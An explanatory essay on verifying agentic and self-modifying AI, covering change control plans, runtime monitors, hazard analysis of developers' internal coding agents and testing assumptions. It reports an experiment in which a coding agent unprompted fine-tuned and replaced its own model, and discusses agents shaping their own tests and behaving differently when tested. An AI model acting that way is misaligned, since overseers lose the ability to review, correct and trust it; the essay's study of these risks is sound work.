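# Do AI agents that act on their own or rewrite their own code need new verification methods?

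## What is being verified, and what the dispute is about

Engineers establish that a system is fit to use by verifying and validating it. Verification uses evidence to show that the system meets its stated requirements, while validation uses evidence to show that both the system and those requirements serve the intended use. Kanal (2019), in *Verification and Validation in Artificial Intelligence*, slides from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, expressed the difference as two questions: did I solve the problem correctly, and did I solve the correct problem?

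Suppose a thermostat's written requirement is to keep the hallway within half a degree of 20 °C, and the installer confirms with a thermometer that it does so all winter. The thermostat passes verification because it meets the requirement. But the family wanted to be warm, and the bedrooms where they sleep, at the far end of the house, drop to 14 °C at night, so the thermostat fails validation. More testing in the hallway would not reveal the fault, because the fault is in the requirement.

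Engineers draw on five main kinds of evidence, for either purpose:

- Review: people, or programs, read the design and the code and look for faults.
- Testing: someone runs the system on chosen inputs and compares the results with what should have happened.
- Formal proof: a mathematical argument, usually one that a computer checks, establishes that a precise description of the system meets a precise requirement in every case the description covers.
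- Monitoring in use: a person or a program watches the running system and raises an alarm or steps in.
- Operating history: engineers keep a record of how the system has behaved over a long time in service.

All of this is evidence about a particular version in a particular setting. If a thermostat has worked well for ten winters, that is some evidence that a redesigned model will too, but how strong it is depends on what the maker changed. Ordinary software updates raise the same problem.

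AI researchers adopted these ideas early. Kanal traced their use to expert systems, programs that reason from rules supplied by human specialists. Verifying an expert system meant checking that its rules were consistent and that none was redundant. Validating it meant checking whether it solved the problems it was built to solve. This worked because people could read the rules. But a modern language model's behaviour comes from billions of weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and nobody can read those as they would a rule. In 2019 Kanal already described approaches to verifying AI as "highly varied" and said some definitions were still unsettled.

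### Making decisions, and changing what makes them

Two features of current AI systems put strain on the old methods, and it is easy to run them together.

An agentic system is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, choosing actions and using tools without approval for each step. The model runs inside a scaffold (also called a harness), which is ordinary software made up of the prompts, the tools, the memory, and the control loop that feeds results back to the model. Suppose such a system takes over from the thermostat, with instructions to keep the household comfortable and the bills low. It might close vents, switch the electricity tariff or email a plumber. The difficulty here is mostly with the requirement, because nobody wrote down beforehand which of those decisions would be right. There are also far too many possible sequences of decisions to try them all.

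Self-modification is a change that an AI system makes to its own code, prompts, tools or weights, or to those of its successor. After such a change, evidence from earlier tests and reviews is out of date because the engineers examined a different version from the one now running.

A system can act on its own without modifying itself, and vice versa. An agent with frozen code and weights may make decisions that nobody foresaw, but the system being verified doesn't change. A spam filter that retrains itself every night on users' reports keeps changing, but it only sorts mail. The hard case is a system that does both, because it chooses how to change itself.

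"Self-modification" also covers three quite different practices, which leave an engineer with different amounts to go on.

The mildest form of self-modification is editing the scaffold while the model stays fixed. For example, the system might write itself a better file-editing tool or a new prompt. *Darwin Gödel Machine* describes a coding agent that does this repeatedly and checks each change against coding benchmarks. Because the changes are text, an engineer can read them, compare them with the previous version and undo them, but reading a new tool does not show everything the model will do with it.

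Updates to the weights are harder to review. An engineer can list exactly which numbers changed and still have very little idea what the system now does differently. Review therefore loses most of its value, and engineers have to rely more on testing.

The last practice is helping to build the next model by writing training code, producing training data and running experiments. The successor is a different model with different abilities, so the older model's record carries over least here. Its faults, however, might carry over. Today's models are occasionally misaligned, meaning that they act against their developers' intentions. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark suggested in *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026 by Claude's developer Anthropic, that these lapses could compound as models build their successors.

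### How much of this is routine

Only the third practice has figures, and nearly all of them come from Anthropic. The company does not break its code down by purpose, so the share that is scaffold for Claude is unknown. Developers generally ship a language model with fixed weights and replace it at the next release. None of the figures below describes a deployed model that retrains itself on its own initiative.

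Anthropic reported in June that Claude had written more than 80% of the lines of code the company merged to production as of May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Claude wrote more than 90% of contributions to the codebase in September 2026, according to the prospectus filed in October for Anthropic's stock-market listing, as reported in Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*.

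That does not establish a ten-point rise in four months, because Anthropic's leaders had already been putting the share at 90% or more, counting scripts and experimental code that the June figure left out. The prospectus does not define a "contribution", as Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) pointed out, or give the amount of generated code that reaches production without human editing. Anthropic also warned investors that no third party had verified several of its operating metrics.

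The figures for output per engineer need similar care. In June, Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It said this almost certainly overstated the true productivity gain, since lines of code measure quantity. The prospectus gives a figure of more than 45 times for the third quarter, but that is an average, and a few engineers running very large numbers of agents could raise it far above the figure for a typical engineer.

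In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude performs, including work other than coding. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI, a research nonprofit. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the levels. At AL0 AI is not involved. At AL3 the AI does large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. At AL5 it finds the problem, solves it and deploys the solution with no human involved. Anthropic put 26% of the work at AL4 in August, up from less than 1% in February, and none at AL5. These figures are also self-reported, because Anthropic built the measure from internal records such as Slack messages.

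An April 2026 project is an example of AI-led research that did better on verification than on validation. Anthropic gave Claude-powered agents an open problem, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much of the gap was recovered between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers recovered roughly 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents recovered 97% over 800 cumulative hours, at a computing cost of about $18,000. Humans had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the agents did the rest. The result was close to a complete success by the rubric, but it did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, which are presumably the ones people want to supervise.

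METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, has now done something like an outside check, spending 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had been rising since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). It attributed most of the acceleration to AI, used largely as an assistant by human researchers who remain in control. These findings concern the pace of progress and do not confirm the 90% or the 26%.

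Outsiders also cannot retrace METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check but defended them, saying the details would help others go faster.

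Even without redactions, the data would have a gap. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) observed in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that existing data consist mostly of capability benchmarks, which may not reflect real automation and may miss whether human oversight can keep up with it. A measure of oversight would be the most useful one for the question of verification.

The loop is not closed yet. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote on November 30, 2026 that no AI system could so far produce the model that replaces it, though one might be able to before long. He announced that Anthropic would let 14 days pass before it used a new frontier model in developing the next. Alignment, security and safety work are exempt. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, which quotes the essay, objects that the company itself draws the line between exempt and non-exempt work. Even so, two weeks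 is a concrete figure for the time in which somebody could examine a model before it goes to work on its successor. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, expects the pressure on that time to grow, since each faster round of development leaves less of it. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, the fully automated version of this loop.)

People disagree about how close the pressure already is. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold that is met when progress reaches twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. The company told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writes that when she read METR's findings, she thought the company had already met it. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

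### What "new" could mean

People who ask whether these systems need new verification methods may be asking any of three things.

They may mean a new principle, a kind of evidence or argument that is not among the five above and that engineers would need even if they carried out all five perfectly. One candidate would be a rule for extending trust in one version to a successor it helped build, without anyone examining the successor from scratch. Testing and operating history do not supply such a rule, and it is disputed whether formal proof could.

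They may mean an old principle applied with new tools. Anthropic, for example, monitors its own agents as they run, which is an old practice with machines, but the scale is new. About 30,000 agents were running at any one time in August 2026 on its most-used internal platform. Mint reports that an online monitor checks every action before it takes effect, and that it blocked about one in 47,000 of the more than a billion decisions made that month. A separate system reviews the activity afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reach a human.

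Code review has changed in the same way. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change before it merges. In a retrospective analysis, the company found that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Very good engineers had missed these bugs, so catching a third is useful, but the other two thirds would have got past both the engineers and the automated reviewer.

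Or they may mean a new skill for the people who do the work. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* describes an internal Anthropic study in which setting up, directing and supervising AI systems rose from 10% of interactive AI sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. These figures measure how much supervising people do but not how well they do it. Thomas Cao, a professor of technology policy at Tufts University, says in Cybernews' *AI builds its own successors* that engineers can become "rubber stamps" when they cannot check agents' work in time. He would rather measure how long engineers take to notice a problem and grasp how serious it is, which none of the published figures covers.

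Someone can consistently answer no to the first of these questions and yes to the other two, and some of the dispute is between people who have different questions in mind. An engineer could cite a monitor as proof that nothing fundamental has changed, while a colleague cites the same monitor as proof that everything has.

Some of the disagreement is real, though, and there are four positions. The first is that existing practice can be extended, because the familiar kinds of evidence still work if engineers apply them to every version, keep the system within limits and build better tools. The second is that new methods are needed, because the familiar kinds of evidence assume a system that neither changes between checks nor adapts to them, and this assumption no longer holds. The third is that testing can never cover enough cases, so a powerful system should act or alter itself only if there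 is a mathematical proof that it meets its requirements. The fourth is that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program will behave as required, so people have to verify restricted systems and narrower claims, and limit or accept the remaining risk.

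## The view that existing engineering practice can be extended

Engineers already certify systems that change after approval, that act with nobody at the controls, and that no one person understands completely. People who want to extend existing practice treat an AI agent as another component that is hard to verify. They argue that engineers have obtained good evidence about such components before by settling in advance what may change, surrounding the component with simpler parts that they can verify, and studying how the organisation around it could go wrong.

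### Approving changes before anyone makes them

In the United States, the manufacturer of a medical device normally has to go back to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. This is inconvenient for manufacturers of software that reads scans, which could improve each time it is retrained on new ones. Since December 2022, US law has let the FDA authorise a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make and how it will test them. The FDA reviews the plan once, and the manufacturer can then make those changes without another application. The law was not created specifically for AI and covers all kinds of medical device.

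The current guidance for AI devices, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), dates from August 2025 and keeps the three-part structure of the December 2024 edition. FDA staff explained that structure in a webinar on the earlier edition, the FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025):

- Description of modifications: the manufacturer lists each planned change, specifically enough for a reviewer to understand it, and states whether people or software will carry it out.
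- Modification protocol: for each change, the manufacturer sets out how it will handle the data, retrain the model, measure performance and release the update, including the results that the new version must reach.
- Impact assessment: the manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of each change, and of all the changes together, against the device with none of them made.

Comparing each version with the unmodified device is a sensible precaution. If each version only had to be nearly as good as the one before, a device could get slightly worse at every update and still pass.

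Once the plan is authorised, the manufacturer checks for each change that the plan lists it and that the work followed the protocol and reached the required performance. If so, the manufacturer releases the new version and records what it did. Otherwise the ordinary rules apply, which usually means a new application. The intended use stays the same throughout.

FDA staff gave the example of an imaging system that highlights possible cancers. Its plan allows retraining to make detection faster, provided that accuracy does not fall below a stated level. The manufacturer retrains the model, makes it 20% faster with equivalent accuracy, and needs no new application. Then it wants to use the system with a different dose of the imaging drug. The plan does not cover doses, so the manufacturer has to apply.

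A plan can even cover updates that software makes automatically. Innolitics' *2024 FDA Guidance* (2024), a transcript of the earlier edition, includes this "continuous learning" in its scope. FDA staff acknowledged that automatic updates are more complex and suggested that manufacturers limit how far the updates can go.

Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026), in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, describe a plan in use. The program Fibresolve reads chest scans to help doctors distinguish idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring disease of the lungs, from similar conditions. Its maker, IMVARIA, added a second model that also considers age, sex and lung capacity. The plan set the acceptance gate, the procedure that decides whether a candidate (the modified version) replaces the incumbent (the version now in use). The candidate had to meet the original device's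 targets. IMVARIA also had to show that the candidate was no more than 10 percentage points worse than the incumbent, both at detecting the disease and at correctly ruling it out.

The team ran both versions on the same 300 patients. The candidate detected 44.6% of fibrosis cases, up from 41.0% for the old version, and correctly cleared 88.0% of the other patients, up from 86.6%. It passed the gate easily because, even at the pessimistic end of the 95% confidence intervals, it was only about 1 point worse at detection and half a point worse at clearing patients. The candidate may not be any better, since the two versions agreed on 96.7% of patients and the differences could be chance, but the gate did not require an improvement. IMVARIA kept the old version as a fallback for patients without a lung capacity measurement, who made up 29 of the 300.

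Some authors worked for the manufacturer, and the case was an easy one for the method because a human team proposed a single change of a kind that the plan already described. An agent that edits its own scaffold may propose dozens of changes in a day. Even in medical AI, only a minority of newly authorised devices still had such a plan in 2024 (28 of the 168 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorised), according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*.

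The EU's AI Act extends the idea beyond medicine, for example to software that ranks job applicants. The provider of a "high-risk" system must put it through a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the Act's requirements. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a substantial modification. But if a system continues to learn in use, a change to it or its performance does not count as a substantial modification, provided that the provider predetermined the change at the initial assessment and described it in the technical documentation. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, adds that the changes must stay within the limits set in the risk assessment.

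Providers do not have to comply with the high-risk rules yet. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the EU adopted in July 2026, postponed the compliance dates to late 2027 or 2028, depending on the system. Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues (2026) report in *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* that the date for medical devices is August 2028. They still describe the AI Act as allowing predetermined change control, and the European Commission has proposed adding it to medical device law as well.

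Lawmakers took the concept of substantial modification from general product law. Under the European Commission's guide to that law, manufacturers need not repeat tests on aspects of a product that a change does not affect. This saves a great deal of work when someone replaces an oven door, but it helps much less with a neural network, because retraining can alter behaviour that nobody was trying to change.

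Connections between systems also cause problems. CERRE, whose series of papers received support or input from members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, describes a hypothetical hospital with several AI systems from different vendors. One scores each patient's risk before surgery. Another monitors patients afterwards and uses that score to decide how readily to raise an alarm. The first vendor recalibrates its scoring system on newer patients, as its plan allows, which makes it more accurate for the elderly. The same score now means something different, so the alarm system may perform worse even though nobody has changed it and each vendor has followed its own plan correctly.

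### A verified monitor around an unverified controller

Change control deals with each version before release, whereas runtime assurance works while the system is running. Engineers build two simple components that they can verify around one that they can't: a monitor, which detects when the system is nearing a limit, and a fallback, which then takes over.

The best-known form is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute in the 1990s. Sha gave the example of the Boeing 777, which backs up its sophisticated flight control software with a simpler controller that uses control laws from the older 747. In 2017, the standards body ASTM International published F3269, a standard practice for unmanned aircraft, and in 2021 it widened the practice to cover aircraft in general.

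Suppose a drone with a learned controller must never cross the boundary of an airfield. The fallback controller makes the drone brake and hover. Every half second, the monitor checks the drone's position and speed to determine whether the learned controller can keep control for another half second.

The drone is flying straight at the boundary at 20 metres per second and can brake at 4 metres per second squared. Nobody has verified the learned controller, so the monitor has to allow for it accelerating as hard as it can in the half second before the next check. If it can also accelerate at 4 metres per second squared, the drone covers 10.5 metres in that time and reaches 22 metres per second, and from that speed it needs 60.5 metres to stop. The monitor therefore has to hand over at any distance below 71 metres. If the drone were certain to hold its speed until the next check, the threshold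 would be 60 metres, with 10 metres covered before the check and 50 needed to stop.

In general, let d be the distance to the boundary, v the speed towards it, a the greatest acceleration, b the braking rate and T the time between checks. The monitor may leave the learned controller in charge only if

d ≥ vT + ½aT² + (v + aT)²/2b

The first two terms give the furthest the drone could travel before the next check, and the last gives its braking distance from the speed it would have reached by then. If the condition holds, the drone can start braking at the next check and still stop before the boundary, whatever the controller does in between. Otherwise, the fallback takes over now, while the drone still has room to stop. If the drone starts far enough from the boundary, repeating this reasoning at every check shows that it never crosses.

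The proof depends on different things for each component:

- The unverified controller: engineers need not prove anything about its decisions. They do have to show that it cannot exceed the assumed acceleration, and that it cannot switch off, delay or rewrite the monitor.
- The monitor: it must calculate the condition correctly and run on time, even if the learned controller crashes or hogs the processor. The safety margin must also cover errors in the sensors.
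- The fallback: it must stop the drone in time from every state in which the monitor might hand over, including in the worst wind that the requirement covers. Hovering must also be safe, which it won't be for long on a nearly empty battery, so the full design needs somewhere to land.

This is probably the best argument for extending existing practice to self-modifying systems. The proof does not depend on how the learned controller makes its decisions, so it still holds if developers retrain the controller or the controller rewrites itself, provided that the monitor, the fallback and the physical limits do not change.

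The proof covers only one hazard. It does not rule out hitting a crane inside the boundary, and a drone whose controller keeps triggering the fallback stays safe but cannot do its job. Aviation regulators have been cautious about systems that keep learning in service. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 concept paper on machine learning covers only models that finish training before approval. The US Federal Aviation Administration's roadmap of the same year separates "learned" systems, which no longer change, from "learning" systems, which change in operation, and gives priority to learned systems. Neither document sets out a detailed route to approval for a system that keeps learning in flight.

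An agent that works with software and messages can have a monitor too. The household agent from the previous section could keep the old thermostat as a fallback, with a monitor that switches to it whenever a room drops below 16 °C. Temperature is easy to measure, and a room cools slowly enough to leave time to act. But a fallback can't undo an email the agent has already sent to the plumber. The monitor would have to check each email before the agent sends it, and engineers can't set a numerical limit for emails the family will regret, as they can for temperature.

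Anthropic's online monitor resembles runtime assurance in that it checks actions by the company's agents before they take effect. To provide the same kind of guarantee, it would need a definition of a harmful action precise enough to verify the monitor against.

### Hazard analysis of developers' own coding agents

A monitor is useful only if engineers know what it should watch for, which they work out through hazard analysis. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to the coding agents that AI developers use internally. The team, which included researchers from the University of Oxford and the nonprofit SaferAI, looked for ways people could lose the ability to constrain, audit, reverse or halt the agents' changes in time to prevent serious harm. They had no access to a real company's internal data, so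 they modelled a typical developer from public documents and assumed that it had reasonable safeguards, such as logging, sandboxes and human review of code.

The study set aside several of the most familiar methods at the outset. Fault tree analysis works backwards from an accident to the parts that failed, so it can miss an accident in which every part did its job. Failure mode and effects analysis examines parts one by one and has a similar weakness. HAZOP, a method from the chemical industry, assumes that each step of a process has a clear design intent, and it does not suit a system in which one part may be working against the rest. Estimating probabilities was no use either, because there are no past catastrophes of this kind to count. The study therefore supports extending some existing methods, mainly those designed for accidents that arise from interactions.

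The researchers chose three techniques. With System-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), analysts use a description of how an organisation is meant to work to find controls that lack something, such as a person to exercise them or feedback to act on. The analysis produced about 50 findings. For example, the public documents describe a power to pause or restrict a model but do not specify who holds it. They name someone who can temporarily extend a deployment before an audit, but nobody who can scale one back. Company staff may well have these jobs, but an outsider cannot confirm it.

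Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) maps who or what controls each part of the system, then asks how each control action could be unsafe. For example, the command to kill an agent could come too late even if nothing has broken, because the warning sat in a queue or the staff who saw it had to wait for approval. According to Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code*, OpenAI says it monitors about 99.9% of its internal coding traffic, with reviews arriving about 30 minutes later, which is long enough for a coding agent to do a great deal. The researchers treated monitoring at Anthropic as equally after the fact, but the company has since described the online monitor mentioned above, so this finding now applies less well there.

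The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) looks for accidents that could arise from ordinary variations in people's work, even when all the controls operate as intended. Carlucci and colleagues found four patterns:

- Controls drift together. Staff grant exceptions, remove alarms that never seem to catch anything and leave review rules unchanged while the volume of code grows. Each decision is reasonable, but they all loosen control.
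- A new model arrives. Its behaviour differs from the first day, while the monitors still have settings that suited the old one.
- Agents' work fills the codebase. Their habits get into the tests and documentation that people use to judge later work.
- Reviewers read the agent's explanation along with its code. They end up confirming what the agent says it did when they should be checking the code independently.

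The arrival of a new model matters most for self-modification. A change control plan might allow the new model but not cover the monitors around it, even though they also need fresh evidence that they work.

The methods needed little adaptation. The researchers used STECA and STPA unchanged, but for AI agents they had to drop FRAM's usual assumption that machines behave much the same way every time. FRAM also assumes that everyone involved is doing their best, so it is the wrong tool if an agent is deliberately evading its controls.

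The study produced a list of candidate hazards. Nobody has confirmed that any of them occurs at a real developer, and the researchers accept that other analysts would have produced a different list. They also used language models to suggest some of the scenarios. Still, the hazards are specific enough for a developer to check against its own records. They concern the people and procedures around the model, so evaluating the model alone would not have revealed them.

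### Validation by the people who use the system

All of this helps establish that a system meets its requirements or stays within its limits. Benthall and Clark (2025), in *Validity Is What You Need*, are more concerned with whether the requirements are right. They argue that an agentic system is best understood as an application, much like the software a business already rents over the internet. A language model may be one component, but the business needs the whole application to do a particular job.

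The developer of the language model therefore cannot validate the application. The developer knows how the model performs in general but has never seen the insurance office where it will handle claims. The people who run that office know which mistakes would be expensive and which would hardly matter. They can learn little about this from a good benchmark score. Small error rates also add up over a long task. Benthall and Clark point out that an agent that gets each step right 90% of the time will get four steps in a row right only about 66% of the time, if the errors are independent.

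They propose a design process that begins with the workplace. The designer identifies the people whom the system affects, what they want and whose interests it should serve. The designer then turns those interests into measurable objectives and imagines what would go wrong if the system pursued them very effectively. The household agent could keep the bills low by never turning on the heating, so it also needs a minimum temperature. Building starts only after these steps. The designer then observes the system at work and asks users whether it is doing what they need. The process continues after launch, because the supplier of the underlying model may update it and change how the application behaves.

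They also claim that good validation may make the language model unnecessary. Once a business has stated exactly what it wants, a smaller model or an ordinary program may be able to do the job, and either would be easier to verify.

Both authors worked at Monitaur, which sells AI governance software, and they did not test their argument with an experiment. Some of their examples of what language models do badly have become outdated since 2025. Their main point does not depend on those examples, because somebody would still have to tell even a far better model what a particular office needs.

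But users can only judge what they see. A claims office will soon notice if the agent pays the wrong people, but it probably won't notice a fault that appears once in 100,000 claims, or an agent that has given itself access to records it doesn't need. User validation is good at finding bad requirements, but somebody else still has to look for rare or hidden failures.

### When nobody can list the changes in advance

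Critics object that these practices work because somebody can describe the danger beforehand. Change control requires a list of changes, and runtime assurance requires that a simple monitor can detect the hazard in time. An agent that rewrites itself may make changes that nobody has listed and create hazards that the monitor misses or detects too late.

FDA staff recommend that a change control plan cover a small number of specific changes, each with its own tests. Such a plan would be hard to write for the Darwin Gödel Machine, the coding agent that repeatedly edits its own scaffold. Under "description of modifications", its developers could hardly write anything more precise than "any edit that raises the benchmark score", and nobody can design a test for a tool that the agent hasn't created yet. If the developers described the permitted changes more broadly, they would still need evidence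 that everything in that broader range is acceptable.

Freyer and colleagues make the same criticism of change control plans in medicine. The plans cover changes that a manufacturer can anticipate, but makers of innovative devices often can't predict what will change. They do not accommodate open-ended adaptation, as when a diagnostic model keeps learning from new data or an agent consults a database whose contents change.

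CERRE sees a related difficulty in the AI Act, which compares a modified system with the purpose for which it was assessed. A general-purpose agent may have no such assessment, and it may end up in a high-risk use, such as screening job applicants, even though nobody deployed it for that.

Supporters of existing practice can reply that engineers should restrict the system enough for existing methods to work. The household agent could set temperatures only between 17 and 22 °C. It could rewrite its heating schedule but not its permissions or its list of tools. It could draft an email to the plumber, but a family member would have to send it. The agent would still make decisions and modify itself, but the developers could list the kinds of change it may make, a thermometer could detect the main hazard, and the old thermostat could take over.

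This is a good reply, and a great many useful agents could probably work within such limits. The drawback is that the agent can no longer switch to a cheaper tariff while the family is asleep. The limits also have to stay in place, so ordinary software outside the agent's reach needs to enforce them. Somebody will want an exception for the cheaper tariff, and people need to resist the gradual accumulation of exceptions that Carlucci and colleagues describe.

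The reply is weakest for agents that do AI research, because their job is to find improvements that nobody has thought of. A developer can confine such an agent to a sandbox and limit its computing budget, and runtime assurance may work quite well there. But if the agent produces a better training method or a successor model, the developer will want to use that result outside the sandbox, and no plan written in advance will have described it.

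## The view that new methods are needed

People who hold the second view think ordinary verification relies on an assumption that stops being true of any system that learns in use, so they don't see the research agent in its sandbox as an awkward exception.

Systems engineers set out the argument for new methods in 2021. They said verification assumes that a system preserves its behaviour, meaning that the same inputs will produce the same outputs for its whole working life. Engineers can't try every input, so they test a sample and infer how the system will handle the rest, both now and in later years. The inference about later years is safe for a thermostat because wear is slow and fairly predictable, and most other changes come from outside, as when a technician replaces a sensor, so somebody knows about them and can repeat the tests. A learning system changes from the inside in response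 to what it encounters, possibly without anyone noticing.

Suppose two identical cars pass the same factory tests, and each then learns its owner's driving style. After a year, one has learned from a cautious driver and the other from a driver who is always in a hurry, so the test results may no longer describe how either car drives.

Engineers also verify systems through stand-ins, such as prototypes and simulations. Once the system has learned something new, a stand-in may match only the system as it used to be. If the stand-in learns too, somebody has to check that it learned the same thing, and that check can also be wrong. If a conclusion depends on ten stand-ins, each with an independent 95% chance of still matching, the chance that all ten match is about 60%. If each stand-in also needs a check with an independent 95% chance of being right, the chance that all ten match and all ten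 checks are right is about 36%.

That calculation is pessimistic because it assumes that one bad stand-in invalidates the conclusion, while engineers usually try to collect overlapping evidence. The problem is also smaller for an AI agent than for a car, because an agent is software. Engineers can test an exact copy of it and need a stand-in only for the world around it.

Freezing an agent's weights does not fully preserve its behaviour. The household agent might keep notes on the family's complaints and treat the same request differently in March than it did in January. If the notes count as part of the input, its behaviour hasn't changed, but no tester ever tried that input. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 262 papers on validating such systems, points out that chance can also lead an agent to take different paths from the same starting state.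 It concludes that validation has to establish how much variation is acceptable.

The argument concerns four assumptions of ordinary verification practice, each of which may fail for a different reason. The evidence on these assumptions comes after the two remaining positions.

### The verified system is the deployed one

This assumption fails if the system changes after the tests and nobody repeats them. *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, published in September 2026 by the AI security company Irregular, describes a change nobody requested.

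Irregular ran two instances of the same open-weights model (a model whose weights anyone can download). One ran a coding agent, and the other ran an application that translated plain English into "kelp", a query language Irregular had invented. The application scored 0% on kelp queries kept back for testing. Irregular told the agent that users were getting wrong answers. According to TechRadar's *Irregular AI lab spots agents switching models without humans instruction*, the instruction ended, "Make sure it handles them. You have full shell access."

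The agent had access to the application's code, the model's weights, and the tools for training and deploying a new model. It traced the wrong answers to the model, fine-tuned it (trained it further on new examples) and replaced the old version. Future instances of the agent ran on the same model, so repairing the application changed them too. Nobody had told it to train or replace anything, and there was no change request for anyone to review.

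The experiment does not show how often this would happen in a real company. Capable models proposed fine-tuning even when nothing in the task or the code suggested it, but they completed the whole update less reliably. They were more likely to propose it when they had access to weights and training tools, and less likely when there was a clear fix in the application itself. The agent had not disobeyed anyone, because its instructions specified a result and left the method open, as instructions to agents usually do.

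Other systems are designed to change after testing. The Decoder's *MetaClaw framework trains AI agents while you're in meetings* (2026) describes a framework from four US universities that improves an agent while it is in use. When the agent fails a task, a separate language model turns the failure into a rule and immediately adds it to the agent's prompt. The framework also retrains the agent's weights when the user is asleep, away from the keyboard, or in a meeting listed on their Google calendar.

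In a benchmark of simulated workdays, the rules alone raised one model's accuracy by up to a relative 32%, which is an incentive to let agents change in this way. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) write in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* that self-improving agents are moving from research prototypes into deployed systems.

### The system has no part in its own testing

A thermostat cannot affect the thermometer an installer uses to check it, but a coding agent may write the tests as well as the code. If the agent is trying to raise its own score, it has an incentive to influence what those tests contain.

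Even tests that the agent can't tamper with may lose their value through reuse. Software teams run many of the same tests on every release, and each release gives a learning system another chance to get better at those particular tests, much as students can learn to pass an exam without learning the subject.

The systems engineers went further, arguing that a system that never stops learning also learns from its tests, so testing changes it. Engineers can't easily reverse the change, because getting a system to unlearn something is hard. This would be a serious problem for a robot that engineers couldn't reset, but with software they can test a copy and then delete it. Reusing tests would still be a problem, because developers keep the versions that pass, so the tests influence which version they end up with even if no version has ever learned from one.

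### The system behaves in tests as it does in use

Engineers choose test inputs that resemble real ones and use the outputs to infer how the system will behave in use. But if the system can tell test inputs from real ones, it may treat them differently. The tests then measure its behavior under test, perhaps very accurately, and its behavior in use remains unknown. Running ten times as many tests of the same kind would only give a better estimate of its behavior under test.

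This can happen without any intent to deceive. Image classifiers sometimes respond differently to two pictures that look the same to a person, so a simulation that seems realistic to its builders may still differ from reality in ways that affect the system. Language models may also detect that someone is testing them, which is called evaluation awareness.

### The requirements can be written down beforehand

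Engineers can't check a system against a requirement that is unwritten or too vague to test. Mirto and colleagues give "escalate appropriately" as an example of the goals people set for agents. Whether escalating is appropriate depends on the situation and may only become clear several steps later.

Learning makes verification harder because a system can develop behavior that its requirements don't cover. For example, a security system might be required to detect 95% of intruders. At first it gets better at detection, which the requirement covers. Then it learns to sort intruders by type, and finally it learns that stopping intruders is better than detecting them and starts locking doors. It may still detect 95% of intruders, but it has no requirement that covers locking doors.

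The systems engineers suggested treating the ability to learn as a need rather than a requirement. The owners would state what they want from the system, presumably a safe building, and engineers would check directly whether the system provides it. This replaces verification of that ability with validation, and the engineers admitted that they did not know what kind of evidence, or how much, would be enough. The suggestion is also a bit too pessimistic, because people who can't predict what a system will learn can still write down some things it must never do, such as locking a fire exit while the building is occupied.

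### Restoring the assumptions

The best reply to these arguments is that if verification only works on a system that stays the same, engineers may need to keep the system the same, which they already know how to do.

Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, the company's introduction to its self-modifying coding agent, describes most current AI systems as "locked in place and deployed" once training ends. Irregular's test system could have been locked in the same way. Engineers would record a digital fingerprint of the approved weights and configure the server to reject any file with a different one. The agent could still propose retraining, but the proposal would go to a person as a change request. Irregular recommends controls on whether an agent may modify the model and on how people evaluate and approve the result.

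Even some researchers who are trying to get models to modify themselves want a person to approve every model that a model makes. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) reports on their experiment, in which a model edited its own weights directly. Its best edit raised its accuracy on held-out maths problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. The result is preliminary, and no one had independently replicated it as of late November.

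The reply is very strong for the first assumption. Irregular's agent could replace the model because it had write access and a way to deploy, and engineers can remove either. The reply also works fairly well for testing, since a separate team can write the tests and keep them where the agent can't read or edit them.

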